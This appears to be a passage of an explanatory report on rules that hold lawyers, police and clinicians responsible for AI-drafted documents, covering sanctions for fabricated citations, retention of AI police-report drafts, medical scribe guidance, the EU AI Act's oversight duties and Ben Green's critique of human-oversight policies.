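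A fine may not stop a lawyer from making the same kind of error again. Two lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. The lead lawyer said he had left the citation check to his colleague. Judge Wang fined them US$3,000 each. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports that a later brief attributed a trial court's decision to the Tenth Circuit and cited it for something that wasn't in it. The lead lawyer said he had checked the citations this time and had used no AI apart from the legal database Westlaw. Wang was sceptical, and further penalties followed.

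These rules govern the people who file documents, but judges also sign documents containing fabrications. When the Fifth Circuit removed the Mississippi judge from the case in which his order had cited fictitious people, it criticised him for deleting the false material without explaining why the order should still stand. The court called his orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", according to The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). A party who could not afford to appeal would have remained subject to those orders.

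The commentary in The National Law Review suggests that lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite when they file, and that the court's software reject any filing with a copy missing. Invented cases could still pass, despite the commentary's claim that they have no text to submit, because a chatbot can write the text as well. The New York lawyers sanctioned in 2023 gave the court copies of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The software would need to compare each citation with an official database instead. It could then also search the decisions for quoted words, which would have exposed the false quotations in *Fletcher*.

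### Keeping the first draft of a police report

Axon's Draft One originally deleted its draft when the officer closed the window, which left no record of whether the officer or the model wrote a false detail. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, combines the work of the officer and Axon's software. EFF's argument is better, because a word processor doesn't add facts.

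California's Senate Bill 524, which passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires police to state in a report if they wrote any of it with AI. The officer must also sign such a report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. While the bill was pending, the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, couldn't comply with it. California departments that use Draft One must now turn on Axon's option to keep drafts.

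Utah's Senate Bill 180, also from 2025, requires less. A report written with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. As passed, the law doesn't require police to keep the draft, so a court can learn that AI helped write a report but may have no way to find out which parts.

A disclosure line lets outsiders find AI-assisted reports, a practical benefit that critics tend to overlook. Nobody can measure the error rate of these reports without first identifying them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office requires such a line. When EFF asked it for reports written with Draft One, the office searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list.

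Stored drafts would allow an even better measurement. A researcher could compare the draft with the recording to find its errors, then with the final report to see how many the officer corrected. This would be the first measurement of how often police officers catch errors in drafts of their own reports. It would also show whether officers introduced errors themselves, except in details they dictated to the software before it wrote the draft.

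The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, doesn't accept AI-assisted police narratives. This avoids relying on officers to check a draft. But unless police disclose their use of AI, prosecutors may not be able to tell which reports to refuse.

### Official guidance on medical scribes

In medicine, most official rules are guidance for hospitals and clinicians. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) argues that the central problem with this guidance is that it depends on a human check it barely describes. He analysed 74 official documents in English from governments, regulators and health systems. Only 13 were specifically about AI scribes, and the rest covered related subjects such as privacy and medical devices.

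The 13 documents largely agree that a scribe's note is only a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this the "drafting fiction". He accepts that review can make the note reliable, but only if clinicians have enough time, suitable software and a way to show that they checked it. Otherwise, calling the note a draft mainly shifts the blame for the software's mistakes to the clinician.

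Some guidance describes specific errors that AI scribes can make. An Australian safety body warns that they can invent a diagnosis or confuse "medication" with "mediation", and a Welsh health board warns that they can turn "does" into "does not". But the guidance rarely specifies how long a review should take or whether the clinician should listen to the recording, so a doctor who skims a note without comparing it with the transcript could still claim to have followed the guidance.

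The privacy commissioner in Ontario, Canada, goes further than most by saying that scribe software should mark any text nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until somebody has. This stops an unreviewed draft from reaching another doctor by accident, but the software can't detect a careless review.

Repeated software updates make checking harder. A testing centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every scribe product it tried, and found that each supplier's accuracy changed as the supplier updated its software. A clinician who has learned that a product often gets doses wrong may keep checking doses after an update has moved the errors elsewhere. Atiku recommends that regulators define what counts as a reasonable check, protect time for it, and monitor how well the products handle different accents and speech patterns.

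His study covers what official bodies wrote, not what clinicians do. He coded the documents alone and, on rereading them, withdrew 344 of his 714 initial judgments about which subjects each one addressed. The correction was careful, but it shows how much such a study depends on one person's reading. He also excluded advice from membership bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners, and that advice may be more practical.

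### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it makes the companies that build AI systems partly responsible for human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), disregard the system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

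These duties are based on the fact that a person can't oversee a badly designed tool just by trying harder. But making overseers aware of automation bias does little more than warn them. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require organisations to measure how many they do catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits.

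The high-risk duties may also not cover many drafting tools. The high-risk list includes some police and court uses but exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and a company could argue that drafting a report is preparatory. The duties had not taken effect by December 2026, so nobody has evidence of how they work in practice.

Another article requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The label isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A government could therefore publish an AI-drafted policy paper without a label after a quick review that missed every false citation.

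### Does a responsible person catch the errors?

Nearly all of these rules assume that a person who is responsible for a document will find its errors. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and his argument has three steps:

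- The available evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. They defer to wrong advice and often override good advice.
- A requirement for human oversight makes a faulty tool seem safe, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected.
- When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the tool is suitable at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

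Green's examples were mostly algorithms that inform decisions by predicting, for instance, whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Nobody can check such a prediction on the day of the decision, but someone reviewing a document can often check whether a cited case exists. The first step of Green's argument is therefore weaker for citations than for predictions. It is stronger for a clinical note reviewed by someone who wasn't in the room, since the doctors in Biro's experiment missed most errors even with the patient's message in front of them.

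The usual reply to Green is that liability makes people check. The lawyer who received only a warning over the asylum appeal told Colorado Politics that he now checks every authority himself before filing. People who know they could lose their licence have a good reason to open the sources, and a court would remove that reason if it excused them because people who review AI output are known to be fallible.

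How much liability should change behaviour depends on the numbers. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each takes three minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth US$300 an hour. The check then costs US$450. If the only penalty is a fine of US$2,500, the check pays for itself only when the chance that the brief contains a fabrication and a court punishes it exceeds

450 / 2,500 = 18%.

With a penalty of US$109,700, the threshold is about 0.4%. Harm to a lawyer's reputation would lower both figures, and a decent lawyer also cares about the client. But someone who believes the tool is almost always right may put the chance close to zero, so even a very large fine has little effect. Hersh's firm and Lindell's lawyers had already faced penalties, but a few failures don't show how many other lawyers began checking after reading about such cases.

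Liability also can't give people an ability they lack. It can make a lawyer look up a case, which exposes an invented one, but it can't help a police supervisor remember an arrest they didn't see or a tired doctor notice which fact is missing from a long note. The reply to Green is therefore fairly convincing for court citations but much less so for police reports and clinical notes, unless the employer also provides the recording and the time to use it.

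### Has any rule reduced errors?

No published study appears to have compared error rates with and without any of these rules. The strongest hint of improvement is the worldwide fall in court cases involving such errors that Keckley reported for the second and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin, who runs the main database, credits greater awareness and better models, according to Henderson. News of large fines may have contributed to that awareness. The Tenth Circuit's rule can't have caused the fall, because it hadn't yet taken effect. Some or all of the fall may reflect late entries to the database, or judges writing less about the errors.

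Critics of the rules have no better evidence. The commentary in The National Law Review concludes that disclosure requirements "are not working" because courts and opponents have caught more than 1,500 AI errors in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. But lawyers' use of AI also grew over that period, and there might have been more errors without the rules. The total also doesn't separate errors in courts that require disclosure from errors in courts that don't.

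Roberts proposes in *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* that federal courts report every penalty involving AI. This would make the count of punished errors more complete but would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.

The start of Rule 46.5 offers a chance to do a proper test. Researchers could take random samples of briefs filed in the Tenth Circuit before and after January 2027 and check every citation. They could do the same in the Fifth Circuit, which has no such rule, to allow for better models and greater awareness. Suppose the share of briefs with a false citation falls from 4% to 2% in the Tenth Circuit and from 4% to 3% in the Fifth. The estimated effect of the rule is then

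(4 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 1 percentage point.

The researchers would need thousands of briefs from each court to distinguish such a small effect from chance. They would also have to take the first sample from briefs filed before lawyers heard about the rule in September 2026, because some lawyers may have started checking early.
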